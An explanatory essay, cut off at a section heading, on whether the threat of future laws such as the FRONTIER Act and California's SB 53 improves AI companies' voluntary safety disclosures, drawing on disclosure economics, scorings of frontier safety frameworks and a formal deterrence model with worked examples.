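# Does the threat of future mandates improve voluntary AI safety disclosure?

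## Voluntary safety disclosure and the threat of a mandate

Voluntary AI safety disclosure is when AI companies publish information about the risks of their systems that no law requires them to release, such as test results, descriptions of safeguards and policies for handling dangerous models. A mandate is a legal duty to disclose, with a penalty for failing to. Before imposing a mandate, governments usually spend months or years signaling that one may follow, through bills, proposed rules or public warnings. Each of these signals is a regulatory threat. It is an open question whether such threats improve what companies publish or lead them to publish the least that will satisfy or prevent a law.

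Suppose a developer has finished testing a new model in the summer of 2026. Its staff checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. Most results look reassuring, but the safeguards failed in one round of tests, and the company has to decide how much to publish. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in Congress, would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would require the developer to publish each of its catastrophic risk assessments, with the results, by the day of release. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The company could redact passages to protect trade secrets, safeguards or national security, but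 it would have to justify the redactions and send the full text to an official at the Department of Commerce. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

The mandate may never become law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's online record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Eight days later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that two senators from each party had put forward a second bill, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies.

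So the developer has to guess, and it has many options for acting on its guess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats public disclosure of outside evaluators' reviews as a spectrum, from nothing to detailed or continuing reports, and a company reporting its own tests has the same range of options. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets a minimum for large developers, which can choose how much more to disclose.

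### The documents

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. It sets out in advance which capabilities would count as dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

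A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model, reporting that model's safety tests and safeguards. Four US senators wrote to AI companies about these cards, calling them "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The Office of Sen. Katie Britt published the letter.

A company makes promises in a framework before it has results, and reports results afterwards in a card. Not every framework includes a promise to publish results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to releasing summaries of its evaluations, and OpenAI to releasing the factors behind its decisions on major deployments. Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its results.

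NHTSA, the US road safety agency, invites developers of automated driving systems to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), a public safety report that no law requires. The programme is a useful comparison because it is older than any frontier safety framework.

Disclosure quality for all of these documents means how fully the text covers the relevant risks, how specific it is, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the company follows it.

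### Why silence survives

A well-known argument in economics implies that companies should disclose safety information without the threat of a mandate. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can break down when buyers cannot tell good products from bad, because they will pay only for average quality. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out a remedy, which teaching notes from Duke University (2025) explain. If sellers can disclose facts that buyers can verify, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, which gives sellers a reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

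Suppose five AI companies have models that would score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on a safety measure customers care about, and each company can prove its score. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 60. The company with 100 therefore gains by publishing its score. Once it does, the four silent companies average 50, so the company with 80 gains by publishing too. The average among the silent companies then drops to 40 and later to 30, and each time the highest scorer among them gains by publishing. Only the company with 20 has nothing to gain, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

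According to the Duke notes, this result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the market knows the company has the information. Neither assumption holds for AI developers.

If publishing leaves a company worse off by the equivalent of 15 points, the company with 60 still gains by publishing. The company with 40 would be left with 25, less than the 30 that customers credit to the two silent companies, so it stays silent. Robert Verrecchia built a model of corporate reporting on this logic in 1983. For an AI developer, writing the disclosure is probably the smallest part of the burden. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing monitoring systems, classifiers or security measures could expose vulnerabilities to attackers, and that developers may be reluctant to release stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Unravelling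 should bring out that kind of bad news. But the security risk gives even a company with good safeguards a reason for silence, so a company with poor ones can stay silent with less suspicion.

Outsiders also cannot tell what a company knows. If a developer has published nothing on whether its model can assist a cyberattack, it may have disliked the test result or never run the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt lets companies with bad results stay silent. In the example above, if customers believe that half of all companies have no score to publish, they will rate a silent company at about 51, so the companies with scores of 40 and 20 do better by staying silent. The doubt is arguably worse in AI than in Dye's model, where chance decides who has information, because an AI company chooses which tests to run and can avoid a bad result by not testing.

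CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a company does best to say nothing when it does not know what its audience wants. For example, a report that a model is very good at virology may please a drug company and alarm a regulator. A cautious developer will prefer to stay silent and get a middling response from both than to publish and risk either extreme.

*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models a related uncertainty in financial markets. Managers choose how accurate a report will be before they know whether the news is good, and investors are willing to invest even if they learn nothing. Accurately reporting bad news therefore loses them investment that an uninformative report would have kept. Similarly, a developer that promises in its framework to publish future test results commits itself before seeing them.

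Unravelling also depends on customers treating non-disclosure as a sign of bad quality, and many do not. Brendel's review of field and laboratory studies found that buyers systematically fail to make this inference, especially as markets become more complex. The studies are not about AI, but few products seem harder for buyers to judge.

The original argument also overlooks that most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish a silent company by buying elsewhere. Economists call such harms externalities. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, treat evidence about externalities as central to the economic case for regulation.

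### The shadow of hierarchy

If the market does not lead AI companies to disclose safety information, the prospect of a law might. Political scientists call this prospect the shadow of hierarchy, or sometimes the shadow of regulation. Hierarchy here means the state's power to command, which *Modes of governance in the EU* (Tömmel, 2007) describes as legislation, rule-making and binding decisions, together with the power to enforce them.

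Scholars usually trace the phrase to the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1994) asked why the modern world contains more coordination than communities, markets or chains of command can explain. He proposed that negotiations take place inside an existing structure, such as a hierarchical organisation, and go better because of it. In an earlier German version, *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, Scharpf (1993) wrote that this setting helps the parties find more bargains that leave everyone better off and leads them to push fewer burdens onto others.

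Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* applied the idea to industries that regulate themselves. Legislators can threaten to pass a law that companies would dislike unless the companies change their behaviour. A company's response depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to carry out the threat and what form it expects the law to take. A threat is credible if companies expect legislators to carry it out should nothing change.

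One claim is that a threat gets voluntary action started, and another is that voluntary action needs a continuing threat to work. A threat could succeed at one and fail at the other. Héritier and Sandra Eckert test both claims on voluntary environmental agreements in European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. In AI, the corresponding steps are a company's decision to publish a framework and its later decisions, model by model, to follow it.

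Some scholars doubt that voluntary cooperation needs the threat of state intervention. Tömmel describes writers who see such cooperation as increasingly independent of state power, some of whom expect people to comply better with rules they have freely agreed to than with rules imposed on them.

### Better disclosure or minimal compliance

The threat of a mandate could affect AI safety disclosure in two ways. Companies might disclose better, covering more risks, giving specifics and letting outsiders check the work, because they expect legislators to read what they publish. The other possibility is minimal compliance, in which companies publish only enough to satisfy or prevent a mandate. Companies would publish more documents in either case, so counting frameworks and system cards cannot show which is happening.

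A detailed disclosure also does not prove that the threat of a mandate contributed to it. Suijs and Wielhouwer recall that many American companies published financial information voluntarily before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 introduced federal requirements. Some scholars have read those disclosures as evidence that markets work well enough without regulation, and others as an attempt to avert stricter rules.

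A threat can act on a company by four routes:

- **Deterring the law.** The company discloses enough to persuade legislators that they need not adopt a mandate, a strategy that Suijs and Wielhouwer model formally.
- **Preparing for it.** The company expects the mandate to arrive and meets its terms before they apply, which is anticipatory compliance.
- **Joining in name only.** The company signs up to a voluntary programme for the sake of its reputation and changes little about what it does.
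- **Writing cautiously.** The company fears that a regulator or a plaintiff will one day use its words against it, and so it publishes less, or publishes vaguer statements.

The routes lead to disclosure of differing quality, and one company may follow several at once. Deterrence is especially prone to free-riding. If voluntary disclosure keeps a law away, every company in the industry benefits, including those that published nothing, so each is tempted to rely on the others' efforts.

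A company may also want a mandate. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports mandatory third-party reviews. A federal bill may appeal to companies partly because it would spare them differing state rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

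### Vague threats, dated mandates and mandates in force

A vague threat signals that a government may legislate, with no settled text or date. In October 2026, for example, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The senators' letters about chatbot risks were also a vague threat. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) dates them to December 2025 and lists eight recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Nine months later the same four senators sponsored the bill that Gold described, so a company that dismissed the letters would have misjudged how serious they were.

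Developers can learn more from a pending bill about what they would have to publish than about when. The FRONTIER Act specifies the required content in some detail, but a framework would be due a year after enactment, and nobody knows whether the bill will be enacted.

A dated mandate is a law that legislators have adopted with a fixed start date. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), a law firm's briefing from that October, gave January 1 as the date the duties would begin. For those three months, companies knew that the law was coming, what it said and when it would apply.

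Once a mandate is in force, an authority can act against a company that falls short of it. Leuz and Wysocki define disclosure regulation as rules together with monitoring and penalties. Only what a company publishes beyond the legal requirement then counts as voluntary disclosure.

How a threatened mandate affects disclosure depends on how far the legislation has advanced. A company can deter a law only before legislators adopt it, and it can prepare in earnest once there is a text. Companies also grow more cautious about wording as penalties come closer. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly convey a false impression in its report on a model. Although the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, cautious lawyers may still prefer a sentence that nobody could call false.

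In practice the stages overlap. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the federal draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed an AI model law similar to California's and New York's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as ones the bill would pre-empt, or override. A large developer in late 2026 therefore writes its system card under a California mandate already in force and the threat of a federal mandate that would replace it. If its next card discloses more than the last, either the California mandate or the federal threat could be the reason.

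## How the quality of a safety disclosure is measured

To find out whether the threat of future mandates improves AI safety disclosures, researchers need a way to score the four components of disclosure quality: coverage, specificity, checkability and follow-through.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a similar breakdown, with seven criteria under three headings. Effectiveness is whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether third parties can confirm both. Effectiveness measures more than disclosure quality, since a company could describe a reckless policy fully and precisely and then follow it.

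### One commitment in two wordings

Suppose two companies worry that a future model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. Company A writes that it "may pause development as appropriate" if a model shows dangerous cyber capabilities. Company B lists 50 network-intrusion tasks. It writes that if a model completes more than 15 of them without human help, the chief safety officer will halt the model's development within 48 hours and the company will publish the result within 30 days.

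Disclosures A and B would score equally on coverage, because both include a policy on pausing over cyber risk. But B is far more specific, since A leaves open what counts as dangerous, who decides and how soon.

B's promise is also easier to check because it is specific enough to break. A could keep developing an alarming model and say that a pause was not appropriate. But if B reports that its model completed 12 tasks, readers have to rely on B's word unless B lets someone else run the test.

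*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with disclosures about training data. Nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data. Researchers have methods for checking whether a particular dataset went into a model, but it is very hard to establish that a company's list of datasets is complete. Readers of a safety report likewise cannot see the tests that a company left out.

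Neither wording is evidence of follow-through, because A might pause every time and B might ignore its own rule. A scorer has to wait until a model crosses the line to see what the company does. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured follow-through on eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They adapted the method of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers' transparency each year. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

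Those scores depend heavily on what the companies chose to publish. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Some of them may have had good security and not disclosed it, since only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. Other scores were too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce either.

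### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed scoring of frontier safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. The study continues work by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The researchers scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe the criteria as an aspiration that AI companies may not yet be able to meet.

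Each score has one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention a practice, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for substantial, excellent and exemplary treatment. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

One criterion is whether a company has a policy of halting development when its safeguards fall short. Company A's wording would probably score 10% on this criterion and company B's 75%. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the overall score, so if A adopted B's wording, its overall score would rise by about two percentage points.

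Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The immaturity of AI safety science therefore cannot explain all of the low scores, because other companies had already published stronger wording.

That wording may be harder to copy than it seems, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but they also note that such companies may find ambitious commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

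The median also excludes companies that published nothing. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, but had not published one. Counting each of them as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

### Where the frameworks fall short

The 65 criteria belong to four dimensions of risk management, which count equally towards the total.

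| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

In risk identification, most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few explain why they leave others out. No company scored above 10% on searching for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

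Risk analysis includes setting thresholds for unacceptable danger, and most companies set vague ones. A typical threshold is that a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", without a definition of "meaningful". Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

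Companies described their risk treatment most precisely when they could draw on an older field. Amazon scored 74% on protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, was 6%.

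The gap between the median and the best available practice is widest in governance, at 55 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is adoption, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The gap in risk analysis is only 22 points, perhaps because good methods do not yet exist. If the prospect of a law pushes companies to do better, governance is a sensible place to look for early improvement, because a company can set up a risk committee within months but may not know how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

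Counting the elements that frameworks contain misses most of these gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found accountability provisions in all 12 frameworks, but seven of the 12 companies got zero for internal audit under the stricter scoring. METR also found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting.

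Their total is less useful for judging whether a disclosure can be checked. The criteria on sharing test results and on reporting to outsiders together carry only 2.5% of the weight, so a company that went from publishing no results to publishing all of them would gain at most 2.5 points on those criteria. The individual scores are more informative. For example, all 12 companies scored zero on the criterion that asks for a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

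### Discretion and weakened commitments

Company A's phrase "may pause as appropriate" is made up, but most real frameworks have similar language about pausing. Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework.

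Some companies also tie their standards to those of competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. When several companies write such clauses, one company's lower standard can give the others a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, counters that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

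The importance of discretion in a framework depends on the framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may suit a company that is still learning which practices work. It is a poor basis for accountability, since a regulator cannot easily enforce a commitment that says what a company "may" do. They judge that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

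Two companies revised their frameworks while the team was scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies to a statement that it "may" do so.

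Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as a model substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, while version 3.0 compares the acceleration only with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils that might review its decisions with an "appropriate governance function". A new provision lets it justify a deployment by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already released.

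These examples include only changes for the worse. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced the same two revisions commitment by commitment and found that each company had also strengthened some commitments, though fewer than it had weakened or removed. A company may also weaken a commitment for a legitimate reason, such as learning that its original threshold made no sense. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot distinguish learning from backsliding when a company gives no reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally.

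The scoring predates that revision and used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4, so the 34% score is for a document that Anthropic has since replaced.

### What the scores leave out

The team scored documents and could not see what companies do internally. Its scores will be too low for a careful company that writes little and too high for one that promises a lot and does not deliver. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies' scores are too high or too low.

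The team also did not judge whether a commitment was wise. Company B would earn the same credit for specificity if it set its threshold at 49 tasks out of 50, even though the model might already be dangerous by then. A company can score well for hiring an external auditor even if the auditor lacks the expertise to find problems.

The scoring also involves judgement, particularly around the border between 25% and 50%. Two researchers produced the initial scores, two more reviewed them, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. They published their reasoning for every score so that readers can dispute it. They also disclosed that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest. The final scores do not show how often the scorers disagreed at the start. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people scoring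 independently agreed on 75.6% of the indicators, and they only had to choose between yes and no. People using a seven-point scale would probably agree less often.

Different scorers can rank the same companies very differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that uses broader evidence such as safety research, also gave DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. Even SaferAI's own 2024 ratings are not comparable with the later scores, because the earlier team also counted system cards and research papers. To measure change over time, a researcher has to apply one method to every version of a disclosure.

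### Why a higher score may have nothing to do with a threat

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared, though some still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The deadlines may not explain the improvement, because several other things changed in the same period.

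The most obvious alternative explanation for better disclosure is that the models became more capable. A company whose model can find serious security flaws has more to test and explain than it did two years earlier. The same progress makes legislators more likely to propose a law. Disclosure could therefore improve while the threat of a mandate grows, even if neither affected the other.

Reputation may also explain why disclosures improve. Alaga and colleagues argued for grading companies' safety frameworks partly because companies might respond to a poor public grade by improving. If they were right, grading disclosures also affects their quality. Companies also copy each other. Once one developer has published a good description of its thresholds, its competitors can write their own with less work, and may look bad if they don't.

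Customers may also want the information. Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported what its models could do, and the researchers attributed this to market forces. Market forces are a weaker explanation for disclosing bad news about safeguards, because a company has little commercial reason to publish it.

Companies that join a voluntary scheme may also have had better practices before they joined. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, since the public record seldom shows it.

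### The comparison that would help

To isolate the effect of a threatened mandate, a researcher would compare how disclosure changes after the government announces the mandate in companies that expect to be covered and in similar companies that do not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates it with Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers can compare the change in insurance coverage in states that expanded the programme with the change in states that did not. The method relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states without the expansion.

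With invented scores for AI companies, the calculation might look like this:

| Average score | Before the announcement | Just before the law applies | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the law covers | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Companies it does not cover | 15% | 20% | 22% |

After the announcement, the covered companies gained 12 points and the others gained 7. If both groups would otherwise have gained equally, the mandate and its announcement caused the 5-point difference.

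The result depends on the starting date. A researcher who started from the day the law applied would find that both groups gained 2 points and conclude that the law did nothing, because in this example the covered companies did all their extra work in advance. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, explain that researchers usually want to rule out changes in behaviour that happen because people know a policy is coming. Researchers studying regulatory threats want to measure those changes, so they have to start measuring at the announcement or earlier. With AI laws that date is hard to fix, because companies may have heard about a bill long before a legislator introduced it.

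Finding a comparison group is harder still. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) lists fixed eligibility rules as one justification for comparing groups, provided that those affected cannot easily choose their group. SB 53 has such a rule, since only large developers must publish a framework. But smaller developers mostly build less capable models and attract less attention. As AI advances, large developers would probably have increased their disclosure more than small ones even without a law, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption.

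Few developers are free of the threat of future mandates. A large American developer that escaped a California law would still have to consider what Congress and the European Union might require, and a small one may expect to grow large enough for the law to cover it. Uncovered companies may also copy the improved frameworks of covered ones, which would raise both groups' scores and make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

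There are also very few companies to compare. With six in each group, if one company rewrites its framework and gains 30 points, its group's average rises by 5 points, which equals the whole effect in the example above. Zhu had only three framework revisions from before SB 53 took effect and five from after, and drew no causal conclusion from them.

Comparing topics within one company's framework may be more practical. For example, a bill might require companies to describe their risk thresholds but not their board committees. If a company then improves only its text on thresholds, the bill is a better explanation than a general concern for reputation, which should have improved both. The inference is weaker if the bill's drafters took their topics from what companies were already starting to publish.

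## Disclosing just enough to prevent a law

A company that wants to deter a disclosure law has to publish enough to convince legislators that the law is no longer worth passing. It gains nothing by publishing more. If companies reason this way, the threat of regulation should improve disclosure, but usually not to the level the law would have required.

Suijs and Wielhouwer use a model of a financial market to calculate how much disclosure is just enough to prevent a law. Two companies compete for an investor's money, and a regulator can force both to disclose everything. The companies decide how informative their reports will be, so the model covers the quality of disclosure as well as whether a company discloses at all.

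### How the model works

The companies, Alder and Birch, each have the same chance, p, of succeeding. The investor earns r_H on each dollar put into a company that succeeds and nothing if it fails. A safe alternative, such as a government bond, earns r_0 for certain. Suijs and Wielhouwer assume that p times r_H is greater than r_0, so an investor who knew nothing about the companies would still rather back one of them than buy the bond.

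The game has four steps:

1. Each company chooses the accuracy of its future report, σ (sigma), which is the probability that the report will be correct. At σ = 1/2 the report is no better than a coin flip, and at σ = 1 it is always right.
2. The regulator observes both accuracies and decides whether to require σ = 1 from both companies.
3. Each company publishes its report, which is either good or bad. The company cannot choose which, because it fixed the accuracy before it knew whether it would succeed.
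4. The investor reads the reports, allows for their accuracy and puts the money where it should earn the most.

Managers want as much of the investor's money as they can get, and accurately reporting bad news can lose them that money. Without the threat of regulation, both companies may therefore settle on a low level of accuracy. Suijs and Wielhouwer call this unregulated level σ_U.

The regulator acts for the investor, who ends up paying for the law. Let k be the cost of introducing and enforcing the law and c the amount the investor has to invest, so that k/c is the law's cost per dollar invested. Let γ (gamma) be the extra amount the investor would earn per dollar if both companies moved from σ_U to full accuracy. The threat is credible only if

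k/c < γ

If the law would cost more than it is worth, the regulator has no reason to adopt it, and the companies can ignore the threat.

When the threat is credible, the companies can deter the law by giving the investor enough of its benefit in advance. The lowest accuracy that achieves this is

σ(k/c) = σ_U + (γ − k/c) / (2p(1 − p)r_H)

The numerator, γ − k/c, is the law's benefit minus its cost, and the companies now have to provide this net benefit themselves. The denominator converts that amount from money into accuracy. Exactly one of the two companies succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and in that case picking the right one is worth r_H to the investor. The formula implies that a cheap law is harder to deter than an expensive one, because even a small remaining benefit would justify it.

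### An example in dollars

Suppose each company has a 40% chance of success (p = 0.4), a success earns $2 per dollar invested (r_H = 2), and the bond earns 60 cents (r_0 = 0.6). Both companies start by publishing reports that are no more accurate than a coin flip (σ_U = 0.5), so the investor learns nothing from them and earns 80 cents per dollar on average (40% of $2).

With full disclosure, the investor could pick a successful company whenever there was one. At least one company succeeds 64% of the time, which contributes $1.28 to the average return. The other 36% of the time, the investor would know that both would fail and buy the bond, which adds 21.6 cents. The total is $1.496, so full disclosure is worth 69.6 cents more than choosing by coin flip (γ = 0.696). The returns and the costs below are unrealistically high, but only their relative size matters.

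| Cost of the law per dollar invested | What happens | Investor's earnings per dollar | Earnings if the regulator imposed the law, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | Both companies stay vague | 80.0 cents | 79.6 cents |
| 60 cents | Both report with 60% accuracy | 89.6 cents | 89.6 cents |
| 30 cents | One reports with 91% accuracy, the other stays vague | 119.6 cents | 119.6 cents |
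| 20 cents | The regulator imposes the law | 129.6 cents | 129.6 cents |

If the law costs 70 cents, the threat is not credible, because the law costs slightly more than it is worth. At 60 cents, the law's net benefit is 9.6 cents, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.096/0.96, or 60%. At 30 cents, it gives about 91%. At both of these lower costs, the investor does better than without a threat and exactly as well as under the law, so the regulator has nothing to gain by passing it.

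In the 60-cent case, either company could return to coin flips without triggering the law, because the investor's earnings then depend only on the more accurate report. Whether a company does so depends on its manager's attitude to risk. Suijs and Wielhouwer measure this with u, the share of a manager's satisfaction that is lost when the company gets half of the investor's money instead of all of it. At u = 0.3, half the money is worth 70% as much to the manager as all of it. Companies with equally accurate reports often split the money, and each manager gets about 60% of the maximum satisfaction on average. A company that returned to coin flips would get all the money when its rival reported bad news, which happens 52% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Its manager would average only 52% of the maximum satisfaction, and therefore prefers to match the rival's accuracy. A manager who did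 not mind risk (u = 0.5) would choose coin flips.

The companies can't share the work this way if their reports are more than about 61% accurate. Above that level, a bad report persuades the investor to choose the bond, so both companies get nothing when both reports are bad. Either company would do better to make its own report vague and collect the investor's money whenever its rival's report is bad. In this example, companies can therefore share the work of deterring a law only if the law costs between 59 and 69.6 cents. If it costs between 21.6 and 59 cents, one company has to deter it alone.

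If the law costs less than 21.6 cents, even one perfect report is not enough to prevent it. When Alder is always right and Birch is vague, the investor never knows when both will fail and so never buys the bond. That mistake costs 60 cents in 36% of cases, or 21.6 cents on average, so a law that costs less is worth adopting whatever Alder does.

### Who does the disclosing

In the 30-cent case, suppose Alder is the company that reports with 91% accuracy. It gets the investor's money only when its report is good, about 42% of the time. Birch, whose reports are no more accurate than coin flips, gets the money the other 58% of the time. Alder still prefers this to the law, under which the investor would often buy the bond instead of funding either company. But Alder would rather be in Birch's position, and Birch has no reason to swap. If each waits for the other to disclose, they end up with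 the law that both wanted to avoid.

Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that this problem may explain some failures of self-regulation in finance. In the Netherlands, a regulator tried to help real estate investment funds agree on disclosure rules, on condition that at least 75% of them took part. Some funds were more willing than others, and after five years they had not reached a satisfactory agreement. According to the model, the regulator might have done as well for investors by making an agreement with a few large funds.

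Other financial cases were partial successes. In the early 1990s, American companies improved their disclosure of environmental liabilities while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was threatening to regulate, but not by enough, and further rules followed in 1996. In 2007, Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, clearly warned hedge funds that if they did not regulate themselves, the government would. The funds failed to prevent legislation in both the United States and the European Union. A threat can therefore improve disclosure without improving it enough to prevent a law.

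In the 60-cent case, an observer would find it hard to detect the threat's effect. Even without a threat, any accuracy between 50% and 61% is stable if both companies choose it, because neither gains by changing its own. Two companies that report with 60% accuracy may be deterring a law, or they may have settled there anyway. If they had already settled at 61%, full disclosure would add only about 59 cents, so a law costing 60 cents would no longer be a credible threat.

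### When a threat serves investors better than the law

So far the investor has done no better under a threat than under the law. This changes when each company is at least as likely to succeed as to fail (p of 1/2 or more). An accurate report is then more likely to be good than a random one, so the company that takes on deterring the law wants to be as accurate as possible and discloses more than it needs to.

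Suppose the chance of success rises from 40% to 52%, the law costs 30 cents and everything else stays the same. An accuracy of 84% would be enough to deter the law, but Alder chooses 100% because this raises its chance of a good report to 52%. Birch stays vague because matching Alder would leave it with nothing whenever its own report was bad. The investor earns about $1.54 per dollar. The extra information under the law would add 14 cents, raising this to $1.68, but the law's 30-cent cost would then reduce it to $1.38.

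This result holds only in a narrow range. At u = 0.3, the chance of success must be between 50% and about 54%, and even with managers who do not mind risk, the upper limit is about 59%. Above the limit, Birch would rather match Alder's full disclosure than stay vague. Alder might also stop short of 100% if accuracy were expensive, as Suijs and Wielhouwer acknowledge. Otherwise, they find that the cost of disclosing has little effect on their results, because a company that saved money by being vague would trigger a law requiring even more disclosure.

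### Deterring the people who would lobby for a law

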